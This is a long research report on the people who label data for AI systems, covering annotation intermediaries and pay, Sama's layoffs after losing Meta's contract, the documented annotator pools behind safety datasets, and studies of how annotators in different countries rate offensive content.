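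The true number may be higher, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the annotation services behind their models. Twenty of the 30 intermediaries are headquartered in the United States, but many of these recruit workers worldwide. The map therefore shows who sells the labels, but only roughly where people make them.

Many intermediaries depend on very few clients. A single client may account for 14% to 48% of an intermediary's revenue, while the client can divide its work among many suppliers. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue before ending the contract in 2024. A year earlier, American workers on Google's AI model had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract to become more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers.

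Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Google soon cut ties with Scale, reportedly to protect information about its own strategy. Scale then let go of 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. When a client changes suppliers, it may also replace most of its annotators, even if it was happy with their labels.

### What does the work pay?

Pay varies with the country, the type of work and how a company employs its annotators. Some of the best evidence on outsourcing comes from a randomised trial of Sama's training and jobs in Nairobi, summarised in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar studied 1,115 young people who had applied for the training. Training plus a referral for a job at Sama raised average monthly earnings by 37% (60% among women) and cut unemployment by ten percentage points.

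People who received the training without a referral had gained nothing in pay or employment after two and a half years, so the benefit came from access to the job rather than from the course. In the trial, pay averaged about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

Grace (not her real name), the Sama worker Arends interviewed, earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax after more than a decade at the firm. The hourly equivalents of the two Sama salaries below assume 22 eight-hour shifts a month.

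| Work | Pay | Comparison with local wages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors on ChatGPT, United States, reported in 2023 | About $15 an hour | About twice the federal minimum of $7.25 | GIZ, from a news report |
| Similar work for the same company, Kenya, reported in 2023 | Less than $2 an hour | Not given | GIZ, from a news report |
| Sama office staff, Nairobi, around 2020 | $301 a month, about $1.70 an hour | 2.5 times the formal minimum | Vota, from the trial |
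| Sama night-shift worker, Nairobi, 2026 | $230 a month, about $1.30 an hour | Below subsistence | Arends, from one interview |
| Appen workers on Google's AI model, United States, 2023 | $14.50 an hour after a rise from $10 | Twice the federal minimum | Silva, from press reports |
| Microtasks of all kinds, one global platform, around 2023 | Less than $0.15 per task on average | Depends on the worker's speed | World Bank |

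The two Sama salaries are more consistent than they look. If $301 was 2.5 times the minimum wage, the minimum was about $120 a month, and Grace's $230 would have been nearly twice that. Prices and the minimum wage have changed since the trial, but a salary above the legal minimum can still be too low to cover rent, food and transport in Nairobi.

### Why do reports on pay disagree?

The World Bank concludes that microworkers in poorer countries could earn more than the minimum wage. It did not measure how much they earned in an hour. It divided each country's hourly minimum wage by the average earnings per task to find how many tasks a worker would have to complete:

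tasks needed per hour = hourly minimum wage / average pay per task

To earn a minimum wage of $0.90 an hour, a worker paid $0.15 a task would have to complete six tasks an hour. This seems possible, since more than 90% of the tasks took about ten minutes or less.

But a worker also spends time looking for tasks, and clients may refuse to pay for completed ones. Suppose she spends 20 minutes of each hour searching, takes ten minutes over each task and has one task in ten rejected. She then earns an average of $0.54 an hour, well below the minimum. If she needs only five minutes per task, she earns $1.08 and exceeds it. The World Bank's conclusion therefore depends on how fast she works, how often her work is rejected and how many tasks are available. The World Bank does cite separate research by O'Higgins and Caro (2022), who found that hourly earnings from microwork were higher than prevailing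 wages in low- and middle-income countries.

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, assesses whether companies guarantee decent conditions. It has scored four of the 30 intermediaries on Silva's map, and all got less than 5 out of 10. One protected workers' freedom to organise, two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. A platform can fail the minimum-wage test even if a fast worker earns more than the minimum. Fairwork also found that crowd workers in the Global South had much worse conditions than those in richer countries, even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well.

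The companies dispute parts of this account. Appen told SOMO that it had since introduced rates that pay everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. In the Philippines, people who labelled data for Google's self-driving car business through Scale AI said they were paid less than the legal minimum and had no health insurance or paid leave. Scale replied that Remotasks workers are independent contractors who choose their own hours, and that its safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. Outsiders can't check either claim without records of the hours people worked, including unpaid time.

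Penalties can also reduce pay. Equidem, a labour rights organisation whose research GIZ cites, found that some workers received 50% to 70% of their total pay as bonuses, which they could lose by missing a target. Some had to label 98% or 99% of items correctly. In the Philippines, employers sometimes took away a whole team's days off because one member had fallen behind.

The reports describe different workers, too. Most people in the World Bank's survey did microwork as a side income. GIZ consulted labour organisers, researchers and journalists, and much of its report is about content moderators and people in outsourcing offices who depend on one job. Such consultations are good for finding abuses but can't show how common they are. The World Bank's survey covers more people but would have missed anyone who had already left the platform because of low pay.

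Whether the pay seems good also depends on the comparison. A job at Sama may pay more than the alternatives in Nairobi, as the trial suggests, and still pay a fraction of what an American earns for similar work. The World Bank and the trial compare annotators with other local workers, while the critical reports compare their pay with what a person needs to live on or what someone in a rich country would earn.

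### How Sama lost its contract with Meta

Meta hired Sama to label data in 2017, and the contract came to support a large share of Sama's workforce in Nairobi. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that Kenyan annotators were reviewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. According to HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026), the workers had seen people in bathrooms, bank card details and pornography. On March 31, Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation.

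On April 16, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that the firm said Meta had ended a major contract and talks to save the jobs had failed. Sama called the change a normal part of its industry and promised counselling and help with the transition. Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* reports that Sama also said its staff received living wages, full medical benefits and access to qualified counsellors.

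Grace gave Arends a different account, saying the staff heard that Meta had left because of the Swedish investigation. Around midnight on the day the story appeared, the queues of work for Meta emptied, and managers then began looking for whoever had spoken to the journalists. She said wellness support was "the only thing that they offered us", and she distrusted the counsellors because they had lunch with senior managers.

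Neither company answered Arends's request for comment. The timing fits Grace's explanation, but HapaKenya treats the link between the investigation and Meta's departure as speculation, and no public document confirms it.

Kenyan law requires employers who make people redundant to notify them in writing and pay them at least 15 days' wages for each year of service, according to Tech-ish. But the law can't replace the contract, and many people with the same skills had to look for work at the same time. The workers in the earlier trial left Sama individually while the firm was hiring, so the trial's encouraging results may not apply to people laid off together.

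In April, Sama planned to continue annotation and model evaluation. By November it was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The letter gave lawsuits as the reason, although the loss of Meta's contract may have contributed.

### Workers' organisations and labour law

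Kenyan annotators have formed the Data Labelers Association. Its president, Joan Kinyua, argues that Meta would pay and protect them better if it employed them directly. She told Arends that technology companies obey strict labour laws elsewhere but find "nothing to follow" in Kenya. This is an overstatement, since Kenya has rules on redundancy, but outsourcing does make it harder to hold the client responsible.

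Organising can be risky. Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019 and lost his job. His dismissal letter said he had endangered the firm's relationship with Facebook, while Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Confidentiality agreements also discourage workers from speaking about their conditions.

He and other former moderators have sued Sama and Meta, alleging human trafficking and unfair dismissal. The cases test whether Meta can avoid responsibility because it never formally employed the moderators. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in November that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

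Platform workers face different obstacles because they rarely meet and usually count as independent contractors, which can exclude them from minimum wage laws and social security. On Mechanical Turk, a worker-run group called Turkopticon helped people deal with mass rejections and account suspensions. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), an organiser with the group, recalls that the site could even ban relatives who shared an internet connection. In late August 2026, Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on September 30, which gave workers about a month to find other income.

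The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers platform work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect an annotator in Nairobi or Caracas, even one who works for a European client. The ILO was still developing binding standards for platform work when Silva wrote her report, and an ILO convention would bind only the countries that ratify it.

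## Who labelled the data used to make AI systems safe?

Developers use labelled safety data to make a system avoid or detect harmful output. This data includes toxicity labels, judgements about which response is less harmful, and records of red-team attacks. The people known to have labelled it include office workers in Nairobi, Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors, full-time annotators in China and many Americans on Mechanical Turk. For some of the most widely used data, nobody has published the annotators' countries.

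### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

The InstructGPT survey is the best record of people from poorer countries ranking a chatbot's answers. It was voluntary and anonymous, and 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albanians, Brazilians, Canadians, Colombians, Indians, Uruguayans and Zimbabweans made up 5% each.

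With so few people, it's possible to work back from the percentages to the number of respondents. Four out of 18 is 22% and three out of 18 is 17%, whereas four and three out of 19 would be 21% and 16%. One out of 18 is 5.6%, which OpenAI seems to have rounded down to 5%. One respondent probably skipped the question. The nationalities from the Global South then add up as follows:

4 Filipino + 4 Bangladeshi + 1 Brazilian + 1 Colombian + 1 Indian + 1 Uruguayan + 1 Zimbabwean = 13 of 18 (72%)

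This total is an inference, because OpenAI published only the percentages. The World Bank classes Uruguay as high-income, so a strict definition of the Global South would exclude it and give 12 of 18.

A bigger problem is that about 22 of the 40 contractors gave no nationality. The Global South's share of the whole pool could be anywhere from 33% (13 of 40), if those 22 all came from rich countries, to 88%, if they all came from the Global South. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey isn't enough to show that most of the 40 came from the Global South.

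The share of annotators who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian (53%) has also caused confusion. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes the annotators as based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%), although the survey did not cover where they lived.

The 53% can be misleading. It represents ten of the 19 respondents, but only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. One person skipped the nationality question, so at most five respondents (26%) were Southeast Asian nationals, and at least five of the ten held other nationalities. Some were probably from Bangladesh or India, since the ethnicity list had no South Asian option, and others may have been Americans or Canadians of Southeast Asian descent.

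Most of what these contractors ranked also had little to do with safety. Nearly half the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, and OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first. They marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement, although they did not check every prompt. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes InstructGPT as having no harmlessness training. This is slightly overstated, since the contractors did rank some answers to sensitive prompts, but they mainly trained InstructGPT to give useful answers.

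### Kenyan workers at Sama

OpenAI hired Sama in Nairobi to produce labels that were only about harm. Billy Perrigo reported on this for TIME in January 2023, drawing on internal documents and interviews with workers. OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021. About three dozen workers, split into three teams, read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI planned to use the labels to train a detector that could block harmful text before it reached ChatGPT's users and remove such text from the training data of later models. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

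These workers and the InstructGPT contractors were separate groups, though both worked for OpenAI at around the same time. OpenAI found the InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, and none of those who answered the survey gave their nationality as Kenyan.

The contractors' rankings trained a reward model, which influences how a chatbot answers every kind of question, while the Kenyan workers' labels were meant for a detector that decides what to block. If the Kenyan workers had an unusually broad idea of hate speech, the detector might block too much, but their labels would have little direct effect on ChatGPT's advice about a job or a marriage.

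The work almost certainly took place in Nairobi, where Sama had its office. Much less is known about the workers' ages, education or views, because the information comes from journalists and not from a survey like the one for InstructGPT. Chalkidis notes that the companies' own documents do not acknowledge the large-scale outsourcing that journalists have described.

### Anthropic's American workers

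Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset from 2022 contains about 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. The harmlessness comparisons came from red teaming.

Most of the data in Anthropic's safety dataset came from Mechanical Turk workers based in the United States. Anthropic had also tried workers from other countries, but largely excluded them after spot checks suggested that their data was considerably worse. The researchers say they did not study this systematically. They judged workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, which may have favoured people who had written English all their lives.

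Anthropic divided the workers for this dataset into two groups. About 30 "select" workers regularly received important tasks, and 19 of the 28 who answered the survey were white (68%). The 68% usually quoted for the dataset covers only this group. A larger general group worked less regularly and mostly did red teaming. Of the 115 people in this group who answered, 94 were white (82%).

The 82% figure is probably the better guide to the safety half of the dataset. The US Census Bureau estimated at the time that 75.8% of the population was white, a higher share than among the select workers but lower than among the general workers.

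In Anthropic's red-teaming study from the same year, Ganguli and colleagues also list 115 people in their survey table, with the same numbers of men and women, the same ages and the same 94 white respondents as the general group above. In their text, however, they say that 79% of workers were white and 66% had at least a college degree. These percentages fit the two groups combined:

(94 + 19) / (115 + 28) = 113 / 143 = 79% white

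(74 + 20) / (115 + 28) = 94 / 143 = 66% with a degree

The two papers almost certainly use the same survey, although neither says so. Treating their samples as two separate groups of American annotators would count many people twice.

The survey is also a poor guide to who produced the labels. About 50 of the 324 workers in the red-teaming study carried out roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, averaging more than 600 each, compared with about 28 for the other workers. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not tell whether the busiest workers resembled the rest. If most of the 50 were retired men, for example, the data would lean towards their views, however mixed the whole group was.

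The workers also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Reviewers from Upwork rated the success of 1,000 of the attacks from 0 to 4, with three reviewers for each attack. Their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

Anthropic published the helpful and harmless dataset, and other developers have used it. According to Chalkidis, Meta mixed it into the training data for the reward models behind Llama 2. The preferences of a few hundred Americans therefore contributed to at least one other company's chatbot. Meta also collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, but did not say how many annotators it used or give their demographics.

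### Other American pools

Google has also used American annotators for safety work. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study by Google DeepMind, recruited only US residents "for logistical reasons". The recruits spent 1,614 hours attacking models and 1,622 hours judging the results. About 55% were white, 24% Black and 13% Hispanic, and people could choose more than one ethnicity. The group was more ethnically varied than Anthropic's.

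A requester can recruit Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans and report a broad mix of ethnicities without including anyone who lives in Africa, Asia or Latin America. This is a common way for a dataset to look diverse. The mix may matter a great deal for judging American slurs, but we can learn little from it about how people in Lagos or Manila would see the same text.

*LaMDA* (2022) describes an earlier Google chatbot. Its 116 safety annotators, including a group in the United States, rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between two. Google's researchers wrote that future work should look more carefully at how they recruit crowd workers and "calibrate for cross-cultural differences in values and opinions".

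### Toxicity data without countries

It is much harder to tell where the annotators of the best-known toxicity data lived. The files that Wulczyn and colleagues released with the Wikipedia attack comments give the sex, age group and education of many workers, and whether English was their first language, but not their country.

The workers came from CrowdFlower, and its workforce was so international that this is only a weak clue to where they lived. If they were typical of the platform, most lived outside the United States. But the task began with a test in English, which may have removed many more Venezuelans than Americans.

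The public Civil Comments dataset also doesn't show where its annotators lived. It contains nearly two million comments from a news-site commenting service that closed in 2017. Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate the comments for toxicity, and up to ten people rated most of them. The dataset gives the share of annotators who found each comment toxic, so it preserves some of their disagreement.

This affects more than two datasets, because Jigsaw trained toxicity classifiers on data of this kind. Some developers filtered training text with Jigsaw's Perspective API, so their language models reflect the judgements of people whose countries are unknown.

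### Two datasets from Chinese researchers

Annotators may live in a different country from the developers who use their labels. A team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing built DiaSafety, a set of 11,492 conversations for teaching chatbots to avoid unsafe replies. Crowd workers judged about half of the conversations, and the researchers labelled the rest automatically. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) explains that the researchers used the platform's location setting to limit the work to native English speakers, so the annotators were in countries the researchers regarded as English-speaking.

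Location is a crude test of first language. A country filter would admit a Mexican who had recently moved to Texas and, depending on the countries chosen, could exclude someone in Nairobi or Mumbai who had spoken English since childhood. Many researchers want careful readers of English, and filtering by country is an easy way to look for them. People in rich countries then do more of the labelling than their share of capable workers would suggest.

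BeaverTails used annotators in China instead. Ji, Liu, Dai and colleagues at Peking University released it in 2023, with safety labels for more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs. They employed 70 full-time crowd workers and compared their wages with the legal minimum in Beijing.

The annotators were Chinese, but many of the questions came from America. The researchers took these from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, generated new answers with language models and had the Chinese workers judge whether the answers were safe. So American workers' ideas of what made a question dangerous could determine which topics the Chinese workers saw.

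### The documented pools compared

The table lists residence where a source gives it and says so where the only information is nationality.

| Dataset and year | Task | Annotators | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attack comments, 2016 | Mark personal attacks | Crowd workers, at least ten per comment | Not published | Wulczyn and colleagues |
| Civil Comments, 2019 | Rate the toxicity of comments on news sites | Crowd workers, up to ten for most comments | Not published | Jigsaw's public release |
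| DiaSafety, 2021 | Judge whether chatbot replies are safe | Crowd workers | Countries the researchers treated as English-speaking | *On the Safety of Conversational Models* |
| OpenAI's toxic text, 2021–22 | Label passages on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence | About three dozen | Kenya | TIME |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rank chatbot answers | About 40, of whom 19 answered the survey | By nationality, probably 13 of 18 from the Global South | Ouyang and colleagues; the 13 is an inference |
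| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | Choose the more helpful or more harmful reply | About 30 select workers and a larger general group; 143 answered the survey | Mainly or entirely the United States | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Anthropic's red-teaming study, 2022 | Provoke harmful replies and rate the attack | 324, overlapping with the row above | United States | Ganguli and colleagues |
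| LaMDA, 2022 | Rate whether answers are safe | 116 | United States, possibly others | *LaMDA* |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Judge and compare answers to harmful questions | 70 | China | Ji and colleagues |
| STAR, 2024 | Provoke harmful replies and judge them | 3,236 hours of work | United States | *STAR* |

Americans appear in the table more often than any other group. This doesn't prove that they produced most of the world's safety data, because companies and researchers choose which datasets to describe. Academic studies normally describe their participants, but companies that buy labels from outsourcing firms have no such custom. Work done by firms like Sama is therefore more likely to be missing from the table than work done on Mechanical Turk.

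### How developers stopped describing their annotators

Most of the useful information about chatbot annotators dates from 2022. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each family and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). The questions included how the company hired, selected and prepared its annotators.

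OpenAI described its annotators for InstructGPT, but Chalkidis found no information about those for GPT-4 or later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the people who choose between answers, evaluate them and test the model for weaknesses, and it makes a similar statement for Claude 4. Neither statement gives the workers' number, countries or backgrounds.

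The other companies had disclosed less to begin with. Google said it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for some of Gemini's data, but did not make clear whether this included preference comparisons. For Llama 2, Meta described tests of reading, writing and judgement on sensitive topics, which may have applied only to the people who wrote sample answers. Its document for Llama 4 mentions data from vendors and little else. The audit found no information about how Google hired annotators for Gemma or how Alibaba hired them for Qwen.

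Competition is one likely reason, since a company may not want its rivals to know which suppliers it uses. Chalkidis also suggests that newer reports focus on test results and new abilities, and that the basic method of collecting preferences has changed too little to seem worth describing again. Developers also rely more on data from AI models. Meta said that most of the data used to train Llama 3 after the initial stage came from models, and some newer documents do not make clear whether the developer used human preferences at all.

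If a report doesn't mention annotators, the company may have employed thousands of people without saying so, or it may have used far fewer than before. Journalists' accounts of outsourced work suggest that at least some of these reports leave out real workers. But without a count, we can't tell how much human judgement went into GPT-5 or whose it was.

The audit is a working paper by one researcher, Chalkidis, who could easily have missed a sentence about annotators in a document of a hundred pages or more. He misread the InstructGPT survey and wrongly applied the 68% figure to all of Anthropic's workers. These mistakes concern details of the early datasets and don't undermine his main finding, because the difference between a full demographic table and no table is hard to misread. The audit stops in 2025, so it doesn't cover what developers disclose about models released in 2026.

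Researchers led from Stanford University launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, in 2023. Its first edition covered, among many other things, whether developers say where their data workers are located. Labour was one of the areas in which companies disclosed least. The average score across all topics was lower in the 2025 edition than in 2024.

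*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for testing the safety of AI systems in several languages, gives the number of annotators for each language group in India and Singapore. Developers could publish the same figures without revealing which supplier they used or what it charged.

The make-up of the online workforce as a whole is a poor guide to who labelled a particular safety dataset. That workforce leans towards poorer countries, but Anthropic took its safety labels mainly from Americans, while OpenAI used Kenyans to label toxic text and a mixed group for InstructGPT. For recent commercial chatbots, there is usually too little information to say whether the labellers came mostly from rich or poor countries.

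## Do people in different countries label the same content differently?

On average, people in different countries label the same content differently, but the differences between countries are much smaller than those between people in the same country. The evidence comes from experiments in which annotators from several countries judged the same comments or chatbot answers. Even a small national difference can change a dataset, because taking a majority vote among annotators from one country amplifies that difference on comments that divide opinion.

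### Eight safety datasets

Few datasets can be used to test this, because few record where the annotators come from. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched the literature for safety datasets that gave annotators' countries as well as details such as age and gender. Only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified.

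The researchers sorted the annotators into cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar values and histories. The zones come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales based on answers to the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Neighbouring countries can fall into different zones, and the Philippines belongs to the Latin American one. Where they could, the researchers used the country where a person was born or had lived longest, because current residence can mislead. Reported nationality can too, since a worker with two nationalities may report the one that brings better-paid tasks.

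They then treated each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + effect of age, gender and ethnicity + effect of cultural zone + annotator's own strictness + severity of the item + error

An annotator's own strictness is how much higher or lower that person's ratings are than other people's after the model accounts for group effects. If zones matter, adding them to the model should reduce the variation in strictness between annotators.

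In six of the eight datasets, adding zones improved the model more than chance likely would, even after the researchers accounted for demographics. The improvement was modest, with zones reducing the unexplained variation in strictness by an average of 4.6% across all eight datasets.

Two of the datasets are weak evidence about countries because the annotators did not all judge the same content. In CulturalFrames, where zones made by far the biggest difference (an 18.5% reduction), people from each culture rated a different set of images, which may explain part of that difference. In PRISM, each person rated their own conversation with a chatbot. In the other six datasets, the average reduction was 2.9%, and the effect of zones was statistically significant in four of them.

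Demographics did not explain much either. In separate tests, age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for 5.3% of the variation in strictness, and zones accounted for 5.1%.

### Chatbot answers, rude comments and hate speech

Three of the eight datasets, DICES, D3CODE and CREHate, show more closely how countries differ.

For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 93 people in India and 80 in the United States judged 990 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on 24 questions, which covered topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" meant that the annotator considered the conversation unsafe.

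Indians were more likely than Americans to call a conversation unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a majority of Indians but not of Americans would probably call 107 of the conversations unsafe, while the reverse was true of only 23. It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to country rather than ethnicity, because all the Indian annotators in the analysis gave the same ethnicity.

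*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers far more countries. In the study, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets. At least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment. The main results appeared in an earlier paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023). On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America. The averages were lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in the region that includes China.

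The four strictest regions were the Arab countries, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region, all usually considered part of the Global South. But the widest gap between regions was 0.39 points, only about 0.3 of the standard deviation of ratings within a region. The study's 21 countries did not include Kenya, the Philippines, Bangladesh or Venezuela, which have supplied many annotators.

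Lee, Jung and colleagues recruited 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label posts for CREHate, a hate speech dataset (*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, 2023). Five people from each country decided whether each post was hate speech, and the majority determined that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

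| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Countries | Difference | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 173 | India and the United States | 13% of conversations probably unsafe to a majority in one country only | p = 0.005 for an effect of culture beyond demographics |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | 21 | Regional averages between 0.80 and 1.19 out of 4 | 25 of 28 pairs of regions differ significantly |
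| CREHate | 1,580 posts | 1,061 | Five | Two countries' labels differ on 21% of posts, on average | 8 of 10 pairs of countries differ significantly |

The p-value for DICES means that, if culture had no effect, an improvement at least this large would occur about once in 200 tries.

### Comments on which countries split

A commenter in D3CODE impatiently asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to come to its senses. Among annotators from countries that value self-expression, all five from traditional countries found the comment offensive, while none of the eight from secular countries did.

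One post in the CREHate dataset congratulates Uganda on fighting homosexuality and links gay people to child abuse. Eleven of 15 annotators from secular countries that emphasize self-expression called it hate speech, compared with only one of five from secular countries that put more emphasis on survival.

Other splits do not follow an obvious line between rich and poor countries. One of the most disputed D3CODE comments blames feminism for the presence of transgender athletes in sport. Most annotators in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the region that includes China did not. With as few as three votes per region, one annotator could have changed a region's majority view.

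To estimate how common such comments are, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quarters and looked for items that people in one quarter would probably call unsafe and people in the others would probably call safe. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items met this test. With a stricter cut-off, the share fell to about 3%.

The 10% probably includes some splits that arose by luck. The method estimates the probability that a majority in each quarter would flag an item. If three out of three annotators flag it, the estimate is 94%, and if one out of three does, it is 31%. The probability that the two quarters really differ in this way is then:

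0.94 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.65

This passes the main cut-off of 0.5 but not the stricter one of 0.7. If everyone in both quarters had an even chance of flagging the comment, there would be no cultural difference, but two groups of three would still pass the main cut-off 22% of the time. Most comments divide people less evenly, but a few votes per group still can't reliably identify a cultural split.

The choice of comments also matters. Davani and colleagues drew half of D3CODE's comments from a pool that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and another 40% mentioned gender, sexuality or religion. Ordinary text would probably divide countries less often. In a dataset on the severity of harmful topics, an average of 742 people from eight countries rated each item, and only two of the 66 items split the quarters.

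### Language, slang, platforms and pay

These differences could reflect how well people understand English rather than their values. Someone who reads English as a second language might mistake a joke for an insult. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they read and wrote English very well, and let them say when they did not understand a comment. Annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China.

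If poor English caused the differences, the opposite pattern would be more likely. But people in poorer countries may also have been less willing to admit confusion, perhaps because they feared losing their pay.

CREHate is a better test of whether language skill explains the differences. Labels differed significantly between countries in eight of its ten pairs. Three of the ten pairs compare Australia, Britain and the United States with one another, so at least one of those three pairs must have differed significantly. English is the main language in all three countries, so a difference in language skill can't easily explain that result.

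Knowledge of local slang affects how people label some posts. One CREHate post contains an Australian slur for Aboriginal people. The Australian, British and South African panels called it hate speech, but the American and Singaporean panels did not. Familiarity can also make people more lenient. The Australian and British panels labeled a post that accuses Malays of self-righteousness as hate speech, but the Singaporean panel did not.

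Lee and colleagues took some posts from an existing, mostly American dataset and collected others in the other four countries. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the older posts and 76.2% of the new ones, which contained more local references. Slang and local knowledge may account for some of this drop, but countries also disagreed on about one in five of the older posts. The researchers examined 400 disputed posts and most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics.

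Local knowledge doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), three people each in India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled YouTube comments from their own country. The Nigerians agreed that 1,623 comments referred to gender, but for 306 of these, no two agreed on whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. The difficult phrases included "man must hustle", which could be a description or a judgement about how men should behave. Each country's comments were different, so this isn't evidence that Nigerians label differently from Indians or Kenyans.

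The use of different platforms is a more serious problem for CREHate. Lee and colleagues recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans through Prolific, Americans through Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans through a service called Tictag. The two pairs of countries that agreed least both included Singapore, so Tictag's users may be unusual for reasons that have little to do with their country. Still, Britons and Americans also used different platforms, and they agreed more often than randomly mixed groups did.

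DICES drew on two pools of workers in both countries. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), which almost certainly describes the same experiment, reports no significant difference between the pools. It also reports that Americans' answers resembled one another more than Indians' did. This could mean that Indians hold more varied opinions or that more of the Indian annotators answered carelessly.

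Carelessness is hard to measure when a question has no correct answer. Nineteen people took part in both rounds of the DICES experiment, which were four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times, at least 13% of that person's answers. Some may have changed their minds, but many of these reversals were probably noise. The researchers removed 13 of the 173 annotators for poor work.

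D3CODE tested annotators' attention with five clearly inoffensive comments. The test caught people who flagged everything or clicked at random, but someone who chose "not offensive at all" every time would have passed. Such answers would lower a country's average offensiveness rating.

This might have contributed to the unusually low ratings from China, which averaged less than 0.6. Davani and colleagues suggest that Chinese norms or the make-up of the group could also explain them, since more than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50. The regional differences remained when they left China out.

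Low pay probably didn't cause the differences in D3CODE and CREHate. D3CODE paid above the usual rate for such tasks and followed local minimum-wage rules, and CREHate paid more than £9 an hour. The annotators also had little reason to guess what answer the researchers wanted.

In commercial work, labels will differ less between countries than workers' opinions do if workers everywhere try to match the same requester. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, argues that workers with insecure incomes often follow the requester's view instead of their own to avoid financial penalties.

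Instructions had a similar but limited effect in D3CODE. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the differences between regions were smaller among them but still significant.

None of these explanations accounts for all the results, so at least some of the differences probably reflect values and norms. The experiments can't show how much whole populations differ, because participants had to read English and find the study online.

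### People in one country disagree more

In D3CODE, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings. Countries accounted for 2.9% and regions for another 0.7%. Agreement among annotators within each region was only 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers chose disputed comments.

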